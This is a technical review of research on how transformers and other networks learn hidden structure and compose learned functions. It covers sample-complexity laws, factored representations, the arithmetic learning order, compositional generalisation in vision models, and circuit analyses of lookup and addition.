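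Numerical checks agree with the theorem. When Korchinski and colleagues varied m, the number of sentences the algorithm needed grew as m to the power 3.1 ± 0.3. A stack of small networks that predicted and clustered its own latents gave an exponent of 2.9, and the number of sentences it needed did not change as the depth of the grammar rose from three to seven. The researchers also tested data2vec, an existing method in which a network receives a partly masked input and predicts the activations of a slowly updated copy of itself that receives the whole input. In four-level grammars, data2vec had an exponent of 2.8, while transformers of the same size trained on masked tokens followed the token law, with an exponent of 5.

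Their explanation for data2vec is an argument rather than a proof. It assumes that newly learned symbols become linearly readable from the copy's activations, which they checked, and that gradient descent picks up any correlation that rises above the noise. They suggest comparing data2vec with next-token prediction on natural data next, and expect both to reach the same representations once data are plentiful. If so, the choice of target affects how soon a model finds hidden structure, not whether it can. Other researchers have trained transformers to predict their own next latent state, which bears more directly on composition.

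These results concern grammatical symbols, not operations. Finding a level-2 symbol does involve a kind of composition, since the network has to turn pairs of tokens into level-1 symbols before it can look up the pair those symbols form. But every sentence goes through the same lookups in the same order, and no token selects an operation, so the grammar can't be used to test a held-out pairing of operations. The grammar also has a fixed tree, no recursion and no ambiguity, which makes it easier to learn than natural language.

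### When one input can stand in for another

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to composed functions. Its main task has the form f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random lookup tables. The learner sees the three inputs and the final answer, but never the intermediate result. The ten operations on ten digits fit this form if x₁ is the first operation, x₂ is the starting digit and x₃ is the second operation.

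Suppose that A turns 3 into 8 and C turns 5 into 8, while B turns 8 into 1 and D turns 8 into 4. The training data include "A then B, 3: 1" and "C then B, 5: 1", so starting with A on 3 gives the same answer as starting with C on 5 when B follows. If the data also include "A then D, 3: 4", a learner can substitute one start for the other and conclude that "C then D, 5" gives 4, without knowing that the hidden digit is 8.

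Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally k-equivalent if they occur in at least k identical contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every context they share. The coverage of a dataset is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training input by repeatedly replacing fragments with equivalent ones. They define pattern matching as generalisation within the coverage. A higher k means stronger evidence of equivalence, which matters because two different intermediate results may happen to give the same answer in one context. This can't happen in the ten-digit world, where each operation sends different digits to different digits, but it can in random tables.

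Coverage accounts precisely for the two tests from the ten-digit example. A held-out pairing can lie within the coverage, because other operations can show that "A, 3" and "C, 5" are equivalent even if A never precedes B. No training composite shows what any second operation does to the digit 8, so a held-out bridge lies outside the coverage. A composer with one shared table can still answer the held-out bridge test through shared-operator generalisation, which Chang and colleagues classify as a separate mechanism.

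### How many composites a two-step task needs

Let n be the number of tokens and N the number of training examples. There are n² fragments (x₁, x₂), and because f₁ is random, a learner cannot infer the result of a fragment that never appears in training. A learner that has to answer questions about all the fragments therefore needs N to be at least on the order of n².

It also has to find out which fragments are equivalent, and a rough count shows the extra cost. Each fragment appears with about N/n² of the n possible values of x₃, so two fragments share on average N²/n⁵ contexts. When this average is small, the chance that they share at least k contexts is roughly (N²/n⁵)^k. About n fragments lead to each intermediate result, and linking them all by chains of substitution requires each to have at least about one partner. Setting n·(N²/n⁵)^k to 1 gives

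N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)

Chang and colleagues prove that this exponent is correct up to logarithmic factors, with a matching lower bound when k is at least 2. The exponent is 2 when one shared context is enough and 2.25 when the learner needs two, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows. A composer only has to store two tables of n² entries each, so for k above 1 the data needed to discover the tables grow faster than the tables. The data still grow more slowly than the n³ possible questions, so the share of combinations a model needs to see shrinks as the vocabulary grows.

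To test this, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch and measured how many examples the models needed to answer 99% of unseen combinations correctly. The exponent was 2.26 for the two-step task and barely changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Mamba, a network with a different architecture, also gave an exponent within the predicted range. That range runs from 2 to 2.5, so the agreement is a fairly loose check. A three-step task, which the theorem does not cover, gave 2.58. The models were trained for only 100 more epochs (passes through the training data) after they had fitted the data, whereas Wang and colleagues' networks generalised only after much longer training. However, Chang and colleagues report similar exponents with other stopping criteria.

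With 50 tokens, 5,000 examples were enough to bring every test question of this kind within the coverage at k = 1. The models needed about 20,000, a third of the roughly 61,000 available combinations, to answer nearly all of them correctly. At 10,000 examples, accuracy rose first on questions supported by more shared contexts. Accuracy on questions outside the coverage necessarily stayed at chance, because the answers depended on random table entries that were absent from training.

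Inside the models, fragments with the same intermediate result formed clusters, which were tighter where the training data gave more evidence that the fragments were equivalent. Interventions confirmed that the models used these clusters to produce their answers. The clusters did not necessarily match the model's vocabulary, so they are an example of the private codes that the next-token loss permits.

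### A variable that acts through two paths

Substitution becomes less useful when an input affects the answer in more than one way. Suppose the question is how old an author was when a book came out. Virginia Woolf was 46 when *Orlando* appeared and 49 when *The Waves* did. Exchanging one book for the other changes the answer even though the author is the same, because the book also determines the publication date. A learner that groups books only when they are interchangeable would have no reason to give these two a shared representation of Woolf.

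Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity and built a task to isolate it, in which x₂ is an input to both the first and second steps. Two fragments with the same intermediate result are then guaranteed to be interchangeable only if they also have the same x₂. The theory predicts that a model will form a separate representation of each intermediate result for each value of x₂.

The models did this. Even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations in training, they did not fully generalise within the usual training time, and using a 1.5-billion-parameter model or the Mamba architecture made little difference. After 36,000 epochs one model reached 96% accuracy, but its activations still clustered by the combination of the intermediate result and x₂, and hardly at all by the intermediate result alone. High accuracy on unseen combinations therefore does not show that a model represents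 the intermediate result separately.

Writing out the intermediate result reduced the amount of data needed. The exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the data needed grew at nearly the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. It only partly solved path ambiguity. The models answered more questions correctly, but their representations of the written result still depended on x₂. This is probably because x₂ is still in the input to the second step, as Chang and colleagues hypothesize, so the models get no evidence in training that the same intermediate result should work the same way whatever x₂ is. However, the experiments used random tables, which deliberately removed the kind of regularity found in the book example, where a model that learned subtraction could use one birth year with any publication date.

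## Experiments on whether trained networks separate hidden parts

The sample-size laws predict when a hidden part becomes detectable, but not how a network will store it. A network that tracks two hidden variables could keep a separate record of each or a single record of every combination of their values, and both could support the same predictions. Researchers test which one a network uses by training it on sequences from a process they built, so that they know every hidden variable, and then measuring the geometry of its activations.

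### Two hidden processes behind one token

Shai and colleagues illustrate the two options with a pair of small hidden processes, each of which is either low or high. A low process always emits a 1, then either stays low or moves to high. A high process either emits a 0 and drops to low, or emits a 1 and stays high. The text shows each pair of outputs only as a single token: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. The letters themselves don't show that A and B both start with 0.

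To predict the next token, a model needs the probability that each process is low. Suppose every choice is a coin flip and both probabilities start at 1/2. A process is always low after a 0, so the probability becomes 1. Three equally likely histories lead to a 1, only one of which ends in the low state, so the probability becomes 1/3. After the token D, it is 1/3 for both processes.

A joint representation stores the probabilities of all four combinations, which after D are 1/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9. These must add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation stores only the two separate probabilities, on two perpendicular axes, and multiplying these or their complements recovers all four. The difference here is only three dimensions versus two, but it grows quickly with more processes. For N processes with three states each, the joint form needs 3ᴺ − 1 dimensions and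 the factored form needs 2N.

The factored form loses nothing if the processes are conditionally independent, which means that the effect of each token x splits into one update per process:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. The model can update each probability separately and then multiply the results. The processes may still influence each other, as long as they do so only through the information in the token.

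Noise breaks this condition. Suppose that half of all tokens are replaced by one of the four tokens at random, and that the first token is A. If it is genuine, both processes are now low. If it is noise, it reveals nothing about either. Each process is then low with probability 0.6, but these two numbers no longer determine the rest:

| First process, second process | True probability | Product of the separate probabilities |
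|---|---|---|
| low, low | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| low, high | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| high, low | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| high, high | 0.20 | 0.16 |

If the first process is low, the token is more likely to have been genuine, so the second process is more likely to be low too. A factored representation cannot represent this dependence, so its predictions are slightly worse.

### Five processes and 433 tokens

For their main experiments, Shai and colleagues merged five processes in the same way. Three of the processes have three symbols each and the other two have four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations. A start-of-sequence marker brings the vocabulary to 433 tokens. Each process has a three-dimensional hidden state that varies in two dimensions once normalised. A joint representation therefore needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while a factored one needs 5 × 2 = 10. They trained a four-layer transformer on sequences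 of eight tokens with the ordinary next-token loss.

Linear regression recovered the state of every process from the residual stream, but it could do so with either representation, so the number of dimensions is more informative. About 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations before training, and about 11 did after training. The factored form would need 10 dimensions to reach 95%, and the joint form would need 135 of its 242. This network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint form, but a network with 480 dimensions also used the factored form.

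The separation began in the embedding table, which turns tokens into vectors before the first layer. After training, the table had about 12 significant directions. This is the number expected if each process's symbols have their own subspace, with two dimensions for three of the processes and three dimensions for the other two. Tokens with a hidden symbol in common now shared part of their vectors.

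To test whether the subspaces were orthogonal, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process while fixing those of the other four. The five processes needed a total of 14 dimensions separately, while the combined data needed 12, so the processes shared few directions. This doesn't establish that the subspaces are orthogonal, because two lines that cross at ten degrees also span two dimensions. A second measure, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, is 0 when they are orthogonal. It fell sharply during training for all ten pairs of processes, but only in the two strongest directions of each. The subspaces are therefore nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal.

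To test whether networks learn the factored form even when it makes their predictions less accurate, Shai and colleagues replaced between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens at random. At every noise level, the networks' representations fell to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise they stayed close to the factored form, and with more noise they slowly added dimensions as training continued. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards factoring that does not come from the data. They trained without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the source of the bias. A simpler explanation is also possible, because the factored form captures most of the predictable structure in few dimensions and any learner that picks up the strongest regularities first would pass through it.

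Recurrent networks showed a weaker effect. A small one needed 10 dimensions and one twice as wide needed about 16, both far below the joint prediction. Architecture therefore affects how sharply a network factors. The role of the loss is unknown because every network in the study was trained on next-token prediction.

### Parallel parts and successive steps

The five processes run in parallel, as components of one hidden state. In one run, Shai and colleagues made each process's rule depend on the symbols from the processes before it, which looks more like a chain of operations. The network still needed only about ten dimensions. But each token determines all five symbols, so the network can update all five states at once. In the ten-digit example, by contrast, the second lookup in "A then B, 3" cannot start until the first has produced 8. The experiments did not test combinations of symbols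 that were missing from training.

Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025), in *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, trained a transformer with about 2 million parameters on Alchemy, a puzzle game in which potions change the colour, size, roundness and reward value of a stone. The network must infer parts of the game from examples in its prompt. Each version of the game places eight of 108 possible stones at the corners of a cube. Potions come in three opposing pairs, and each pair moves stones back and forth along one direction of the cube. The prompt left out every example of one pair, and the network had to predict which stone a missing potion would produce. Saha and colleagues used 1,571 versions of the game, kept a tenth of them for testing only, and computed the loss only on the answers.

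Leaving out one pair of potions cuts the cube into two halves, and the correct stone is always in the half opposite the starting stone. Accuracy is therefore a product of three probabilities:

P(correct) = P(one of the eight stones) × P(right half, given one of the eight) × P(right stone, given the right half)

The network learned these parts at different times. By about epoch 100 it almost always chose one of the eight stones, which alone makes one answer in eight correct. By about epoch 240 it could identify the right stone within the right half, but it did not reliably choose that half until about epoch 320.

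This order seems backwards, and Saha and colleagues attribute it to the reward values. Neighbouring stones have predictable rewards, so the network first learned to choose a neighbour of the starting stone. Two of the three neighbours are in the wrong half, and its choice of half temporarily got worse. When the researchers hid all the reward values in the prompt, accuracy fell below 10%. The network learned distinct parts of the structure, starting with those that had the easiest clues, but these stages describe its answers and do not show that its activations represent each part separately.

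In a second task, the prompt showed the effect of each potion on its own, and the network had to predict the result of two to five potions in a row. It learned this about as quickly for long sequences as for short ones. Potions from different pairs act on different directions of the cube, so the network could have worked out the stone's position along each direction in parallel instead of following it from corner to corner. The network took longer to learn the reverse task, in which the prompt showed only the results of several potions in a row and it had to infer the effect of a single potion. This delay grew with the length of the sequences.

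### A hidden cause that the network uses

In a third experiment, the network had to predict one visible item from another through a hidden cause. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, generated groups of three tokens that stood for a cause and its two effects. Each was either plus or minus, and each effect matched the cause with probability p. The tokens appeared in random order, so the cause could come last. The data had three contexts, each with its own six tokens and its own p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

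Suppose p is 0.8. One plus effect makes the odds 4 to 1 that the cause is plus, and a second raises them to 16 to 1. Two effects with opposite values cancel out. Each effect adds or subtracts λ = log(p / (1 − p)) from the log odds. The effects are also correlated because they share a cause. After one plus, the other effect is plus with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The belief about the cause is therefore a kind of intermediate result, which brings this task closer to composition than Shai and colleagues' parallel processes.

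Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers of 4,051 parameters each on next-token prediction. In one context per network, they excluded the cause from training whenever it came after both effects, so training never required the network to combine two pieces of evidence in that context. Its error on these cases was about ten times its overall error, but far below that of a random baseline. The networks had applied much of the method they learned in the other two contexts.

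The token embeddings had one component for the variable (the cause or one of the effects) and another for its value. Attention averaged the tokens seen so far, which left one direction in the residual stream for the belief about the cause. This direction encoded whether the evidence favoured plus or minus, but not whether it came from one effect or two. The final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size, made the belief larger when the evidence came from two effects. This happened because the three variable components sum to zero, so the average of any two is shorter than one alone, and rescaling a shorter vector makes the belief larger. The size of the variable component therefore changed the effect of the belief, even though the two had separate directions. In the held-out context, the vector shrank only 67% as much as in the others, and the networks underestimated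 the combined evidence.

An intervention showed that the networks used the belief. When Mohammadpour and Franke added fixed amounts along its direction, the predictions for the cause and for the unseen effect both shifted roughly as Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it connects the intermediate value to two outputs. But the result is limited to tiny networks, and the cause is a visible token in every group, so the networks did not have to discover a variable that never appears in the text.

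### When learning follows correlations

These experiments used data whose hidden parts leave clear statistical traces. In arithmetic, the parts of the standard procedure may leave no such traces. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with about 10 million parameters to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The standard procedure starts with the units and carries to the left, but the networks learned the thousands digit first, then the other digits in order down to the units. This happened even when the training answers were written backwards, units first, which makes each carry available before the digit that needs it.

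Zhao and colleagues explain the order by how well each digit of the input numbers predicts a digit of the sum. The hundreds digit of one number helps to predict the thousands digit of the sum. The units digit of one number doesn't help to predict the units digit of the sum unless the carry is known, because the other three numbers make every value equally likely. For example, if the units column carries nothing, its total is below 10, so a 9 in that column means the sum must end in 9. A network that has partly learned the higher digits has information about the carries, which makes the lower digits easier to learn.

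Two further tests support this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of each answer with a random digit from 0 to 3, the networks failed to learn most of the lower digits after hundreds of thousands of training steps. The random digits themselves might have disrupted training, so in another run they kept the correct answers and removed only the thousands digit from the loss. Error rates on the other three digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from guessing. In that run the thousands digit came last in the answer, so the networks needed a training signal from a later token to learn the earlier digits.

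An unusual learning order does not necessarily lead to a faulty method, and the networks eventually learned to add. Zhao and colleagues apply the term "shattered compositionality" most strongly to cases where partly learned skills interfere with one another. In sorting, the networks learned to compare digits in all four positions at about the same time, although a lower digit matters only when the higher digits are equal. They sometimes swapped the last digits of two numbers, producing numbers that were not in the input. Such mixing errors occurred in 6.63% of test cases where two digit positions gave conflicting cues, as in 6589 and 6682, and in 3.61% where the cues agreed, as in 6582 and 6689.

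The reversed order in addition also appeared in a network with about 100 million parameters and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the task. Two formats with written working changed how learning progressed but did not restore the usual order. Zhao and colleagues also tested ten open language models on 50 word problems and found that accuracy fell as they added up to six more terms to the sum. The models often left out or repeated a term, which resembles the mixing errors, but any method has more chances to fail on a longer sum.

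These findings conflict less with the factoring results than they first seem to. In both cases, the networks learned structure that showed up as correlations between tokens. Shai and colleagues' processes each produce their own correlations, so learning from correlations separates them, but the lower digits have no useful correlation with single input digits until the network has learned something about the carries. Zhao and colleagues studied only the networks' outputs, so their results do not show how the networks represented the skills internally.

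The fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2025, concerns internal structure. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, a network may store the same knowledge in fragments across different contexts and entangle it with unrelated functions, possibly because of the order in which it learned them. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the learning orders they observed produce such representations. Shai and colleagues present their own results as a reason for optimism. In the ten-digit example, a mild form of fracture would be the composer with two tables, which can have a fact in one table but not the other. A severe form would have a separate copy of B for every operation that might come before it. Each copy could be accurate on trained pairs, but none would help with a held-out pairing.

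### Whether composition needs separation

Computer vision researchers have been studying for longer whether separated representations lead to correct answers on new combinations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) reviews this work. Montero and colleagues found that image models that separated factors such as shape and position well could still fail on new combinations when the factors interacted. Xu and colleagues found only limited evidence that separation helped.

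In their own experiment, Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz gave networks the factors already separated, so the networks did not have to find them. They described each object by hand-made codes for properties such as shape, size, position and colour, then trained networks to copy one property from one object to another. They withheld certain combinations, such as red squares, during training. A layer of ordinary attention had a higher loss on these combinations than a layer designed to bind each value to its property. Because both layers received separated factors, the difference came from how they used them. The experiment compared only single layers, and stacking several might reduce the gap.

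Separating the parts of a readout can also help it recognise combinations withheld from training. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Support×Operation Factorization*, trained readouts on a fixed image model to recognise where and how an image had changed, withholding one of the nine combinations each time. A readout that separated place from type of change identified 84.1% of withheld cases, against 65.3% for one that mixed them, when both were given information about the two parts. The researchers built this separation into the readout, so the results don't show that a network would learn it without that design.

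A theoretical argument supports the view that separation is necessary. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, consider an image model that turns each image into a vector, and simple linear classifiers that read concepts such as colour and shape from it. They require the classifiers to be correct on every combination and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. For yes-or-no concepts and standard training, they prove that the vector must then be a sum of one part per concept:

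z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

Changing one concept must also move the vector at a right angle to the movement for any other concept.

With two colours and two shapes, the four vectors must form a rectangle. The sum rule makes them a parallelogram, since going from red to blue is the same movement for squares and circles. The requirement that the classifiers agree makes the angles right angles, because in a slanted parallelogram the line that best separates red from blue can tilt depending on which corner is missing from training, while in a rectangle it stays the same.

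Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that this geometry is sufficient in the same setting. Their proof assumes that the vectors for unseen combinations already fit the pattern, so it is consistent with the vision failures. A real image model may separate the factors on familiar images but produce vectors that don't fit the pattern on new ones, or a later network may misuse factors that are still separate.

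Pretrained vision models only partly have the required geometry. Across several model families, sums of one part per concept explained about 40% to 60% of the variance in the relevant directions, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Models that fitted the pattern better also recognised concepts more accurately in unseen combinations. The models differ in many ways, so this correlation does not show that better geometry caused the higher accuracy.

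The theorem does not show that composing operations requires separation. It covers linear classifiers that recognize concepts appearing side by side in an image and that must agree across training sets. Computing g(f(x)) requires a later layer, which need not be linear, to use an intermediate result. In Chang and colleagues' path-ambiguity experiment, which falls outside the theorem's assumptions, one network answered most unseen combinations without a separate representation of the intermediate result, so separation is not always necessary.

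## Experiments on composing learned functions

Researchers test composition by defining a set of functions, training small transformers on some combinations of them, and testing the transformers on the rest. They know the intermediate result of every combination, so they can compare the steps a network uses to compute an answer with the steps that generated the data.

### Chains with and without written steps

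Ramesh and colleagues established the basic design of these experiments. Their functions act on strings of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. A bijection replaces each symbol using a one-to-one table, like the operations in the ten-digit example, and a permutation rearranges the six positions. The prompt lists the functions in order and then gives the string. In the main experiments, the list has five places. Each place holds either one of its own four bijections or the identity function, which changes nothing, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible compositions.

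The models were 12-layer transformers trained with the ordinary next-token loss on 100,000 sequences per training set. Some training sets covered a random sample of the compositions. Another, called "base", covered only the 21 compositions that contain at most one bijection.

| Format | Functions | Compositions in training | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step | five bijections | 30–100 of 3,125 | nearly perfect |
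| Step-by-step | five bijections | base only (21) | fails |
| Direct | five bijections | 2,000 of 3,125 | fails |
| Direct | one bijection, one permutation | 250 of 625 | succeeds |

In the step-by-step format, adding ten longer compositions to the base set was enough for the transformers to handle nearly all 3,125.

Each forward pass in the step-by-step format applies only one function, and even a one-layer transformer could do this. Its attention block picked out the next function and the symbol to apply it to, and probes of the activations suggested that the feed-forward block looked up the result. The direct format requires all five lookups in one forward pass. Ramesh and colleagues prove that a transformer with as many layers as functions can compose in this format, so training failed to produce a solution that the architecture can represent. More training might have changed the result,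 since they trained for 100 epochs and Wang and colleagues' networks composed stored facts only after very long training.

The direct format did work for a bijection combined with a permutation. Ramesh and colleagues speculate that this is because a bijection acts on a symbol's value and a permutation on its position. Replacing the symbols and then rearranging them also gives the same string as rearranging them first. A network can therefore do the two steps in whichever order its layers allow, which makes this an easier test than composing two lookups.

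Even with written steps, the transformers could not apply every function in every place in the list. If a bijection had appeared only in the first place during training, they could apply it there in new combinations but not in the third place. Adding 100 compositions with functions in unusual places to the training data helped only partly. No training set led to full success on the roughly 4 million compositions in which any function may appear in any place.

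Gray's operator benchmark chains two functions and leaves one pairing out of training. A small transformer receives five integers between 0 and 63. It must work out which two of seven operators connect the first four numbers, then apply them with the fifth number in place of the third. For example, 5, 3, 12 and 14 fit the operators XOR and OR, which compare binary digits, because 5 XOR 3 is 6 and 6 OR 12 is 14. If the fifth number is 17, the correct output is that 5 XOR 3 is 6 and 6 OR 17 is 23, along with the names of both operators.

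Gray analysed four held-out pairs in detail. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 28.2% to 73.2% with the steps written out, and from 6.1% to 33.3% without the intermediate calculations in training. The average fell from about 53% to 21%, a larger drop than the rough halving Gray reports. Kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical baseline, scored between 0% and 18.2%, so the evidence for composition without written steps is modest.

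The network did seem to identify the two operators separately. When Gray replaced the third and fourth numbers with values that fitted a different second operator, the network usually changed its answer for the second operator and kept its answer for the first. Replacing the first two numbers in the same way usually changed its answer for the first operator and kept its answer for the second. These tests used examples with the operators XOR and OR. They show which inputs determine each operator, but not where the network stores the operators.

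### Right answers from a different decomposition

A network can fit composite data using different steps from those that generated the data. In *Anchor Function*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used four special tokens, called anchors, that each stand for adding a fixed amount: +5, +1, −2 or −5. Each nine-token input contains a number followed by two anchors, surrounded by unrelated numbers, and the network must apply both anchors to the number before them. Training covered 15 of the 16 ordered pairs and used the answer-only loss, so the data did not specify the value after the first anchor.

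Suppose the number is 64, followed by anchors 2 and 3, which stand for +1 and −2. The generating functions give

f₂(64) = 65, then f₃(65) = 63

A ten-layer network gave the right answer at the second anchor. At the first anchor, however, its output was 66. Zhang and colleagues describe its two steps as

f₂(f₂(64)) = 66, then f₃(f₂⁻¹(66)) = f₃(65) = 63

The network applies the first function twice, and its second step undoes the extra application before it applies the second function. For any two shifts a and b, the steps are

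(x + 2a) + (b − a) = x + a + b

The relabelling argument applies here, since the loss depends only on the sum and not on how the network divides it. This case goes further than a fixed relabelling, because the second step depends on the first anchor. After +1, the anchor for −2 subtracts 3, but after +5 it would subtract 7. The network has therefore not learned "subtract 2" as an operation it can apply to any number it receives.

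The network may not have applied two operations in sequence. The 66 is a final-layer output at the first anchor's position, where it is not counted in the loss. Later positions can use only the activations of earlier layers at that position, so the output is not used in the rest of the calculation. Because attention takes weighted averages, the network could instead average the shifts it has seen so far and add twice that average to x. This would give x + 2a after the first anchor and x + a + b after the second. It would account for all three examples that Zhang and colleagues give, without using an intermediate result.

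Results from a variant of the task fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used one pair of anchors only for the first step and another pair only for the second, with unrelated numbers between them. In the examples they give, the network's output after the first anchor matched the generating function, and the network repeated that output until the second anchor arrived. Since no anchor served in both steps, nothing in the task favored treating the first as half of a repeated pair.

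Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how a network can answer held-out pairings by substitution. Training included anchors 4 and 9 with other partners but never with each other, and the network did poorly on the pairs "4, 9" and "9, 4". They then added anchor 3, which has the same function as 9, and trained it with the other anchors, including 4. With enough data, the network answered "4, 9" and "9, 4" correctly. The coverage principle predicts this because anchors 3 and 9 give the same answers with anchors 1 and 2, so either can replace the other with anchor 4.

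The size of the initial weights also affects which solution a network finds. In *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) assigned the shifts +5, +1, −2 and −8 to anchors 1 to 4. In training, they deliberately gave the pair "3, 4" the answer x − 6 instead of the correct x − 10, and they held out the mirrored pair "4, 3". A network that composed the two functions should subtract 10 for the held-out pair, while one that treated mirrored pairs alike should subtract 6.

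Networks with small initial weights subtracted 10, while those with larger ones subtracted 6. With still larger initial weights, deep networks did badly even on pairs they had seen in training. GPT-2 models followed a similar pattern, and within limits a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay also favoured composition. The researchers attribute this to how much each solution requires a network to encode. A network that composes needs only four functions, whereas one that treats mirrored pairs alike needs ten mappings, and small weights have to grow during training before they can encode much.

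The mirror rule fits all 15 training pairs, because additions give the same result in either order, while composition fits only 14. As in Liška and colleagues' experiment, networks with the same data and loss learned different rules. The results do not show that the small-weight networks used an intermediate result, because those networks could have added the two shifts first and applied the total once. The accuracies come from the best of nine learning rates for each random seed, so they show what each setting can achieve more than what it usually achieves.

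### Whether learning the steps helps with the whole task

If a network stores operations as reusable parts, training on the separate steps should make the composite task easier to learn. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* by training a 150-million-parameter LLaMA model from scratch on four tasks and their sub-tasks.

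One task gives the model a list of short strings. Starting from the first, the model repeatedly moves to the string whose first two characters match the last two of the current one. For each string it reaches, it outputs only the string's right-hand neighbour. Because the intermediate strings never appear in its answer, the model must find each next output within one forward pass by going left from its previous output, moving to the matching string, and then going right.

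The sub-tasks, which covered each of these operations, were copying a list forwards, copying it backwards, following the links, and a verbose version of the full task that writes out both the linked strings and their neighbours. The model mastered all the sub-tasks but needed about a million examples of the composite task, roughly ten times as many as it needed for all the sub-tasks together. Training with the sub-tasks gave no significant advantage over training on the composite task alone. Results were similar for the other three tasks, which included multiplication.

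Thomm and colleagues gave the sub-tasks as ready-made parts to a simple search algorithm with 121 adjustable settings, and it learned the composite task from a single example. The composite rule was therefore not hard to find for a learner that already had the operations, and the transformer's difficulty was in connecting what it had learned. This agrees with Ramesh and colleagues' finding that transformers trained on the base set learned single functions but not how to chain them.

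Thomm and colleagues computed the next-token loss on every token. Computing it only on the answer gave worse results, so the choice of loss did not explain the difficulty. Training directly on the hidden steps did help. They added two outputs to the middle layers of a smaller model, with 28 million parameters, and trained them to predict the neighbouring string and the linked string beside it. This model learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger model without the added outputs scored 0% with the same amount of data.

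Transfer in the other direction worked better. A model that had already learned the composite task learned the verbose version more easily than a new model did. Similarly, a model that had learned another of the composite tasks learned to follow the links more easily. But the verbose version still took between 25,000 and 50,000 examples, a significant fraction of what a new model needs. Thomm and colleagues suggest that the model may learn some of the operations from the composite task alone, though inefficiently.

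This asymmetry may arise because sub-task practice stores an operation only in layers where the composite task cannot use it, which is the weakness of the composer with two tables. The study did not examine the models' internal computations, so this explanation is a conjecture. The study also dates from 2024, and its models were trained only on these tasks, without the varied practice in combining steps that ordinary text may provide.

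### Circuits that combine operations

Studying a network's internal circuits can show whether it reuses the same parts for different problems. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) examined a transformer with a two-layer encoder and a two-layer decoder that learns each function from its prompt. Suppose the prompt defines A as red, B as blue and D as pink, and gives "B S D" the value "pink blue pink". The network must then find the value of "A S B". The function S outputs the color of the letter to its right, then the one to its left, then the one to its right again, so the answer is "blue red blue".

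The network solves this with attention heads, which are separate units within an attention block. Some heads turn the example into a list of positions (third, first, third). Others label the colours by where their symbols appear in the question, so red becomes "first" and blue becomes "third". The decoder then goes through the list and outputs the colour with each label. Because the list contains only positions, the same circuit can apply any function of this kind to any colours.

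Tang and colleagues tested this account by swapping the position labels of the two symbols inside the network. Attention moved to the wrong colour, as predicted, but accuracy fell only from 94% to 76% because other heads did the same work. Probes did no better than chance at identifying which function a prompt used, so the network seems to have no separate vector for each function.

The circuit depends heavily on word order. If S comes first, as in "S A B", accuracy drops to chance. Each question applies only one function, so the study shows that one circuit serves many functions, but not whether it would work on the output of another function.

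A second study does compare inputs given directly with inputs the network must first look up. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after division by 59. Each operand could be a number or one of 12 variables whose value was given earlier in the sequence. For example, with the assignments "c 1" and "f 17", the question "f + 19" has the answer 36. The two operations are looking up a variable's value and adding.

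The training data omitted about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 whenever c was 1. Some variables also never appeared in one of the two operand positions. The network nevertheless scored 99.4% on test questions with missing number pairs and 99.6% on those with variables in new positions.

The circuit works as follows:

1. In the first layer, each assigned number receives information about the variable before it, and the final position receives information about the two operands.
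2. In the second layer, the final position attends to the two numbers to be added. If an operand is a variable, it attends to the number labelled with that variable.
3. The second layer's feed-forward block adds the numbers.

The same feed-forward block does the addition in both cases. Just before it, the activations for "b + 4" with b equal to 3 were nearly the same as for "3 + 4". Exoo and colleagues then isolated this part of the network and gave it the processed vectors for each pair of numbers, without the attention that normally selects them. It added 99.94% of the pairs correctly. Probes could recover the answer only after the feed-forward block, so the addition happens there.

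The network learned to add plain numbers first, within about 5,000 training steps. It learned to look up the values of variables shortly afterwards, but took until about step 16,000 to do this for a variable in an operand position excluded from training. Exoo and colleagues give a theoretical reason why being able to add could help the network learn the lookup. Suppose c is 5 and the question is c + 3. At first, the network's attention focuses on the 3 and gives a little weight to every other number in the sequence. Because the network can already add 5 and 3, more weight on the 5 makes the correct answer, 8, more likely. The gradient therefore strengthens attention to the 5, and with it the link between the c in the question and the c in the assignment.

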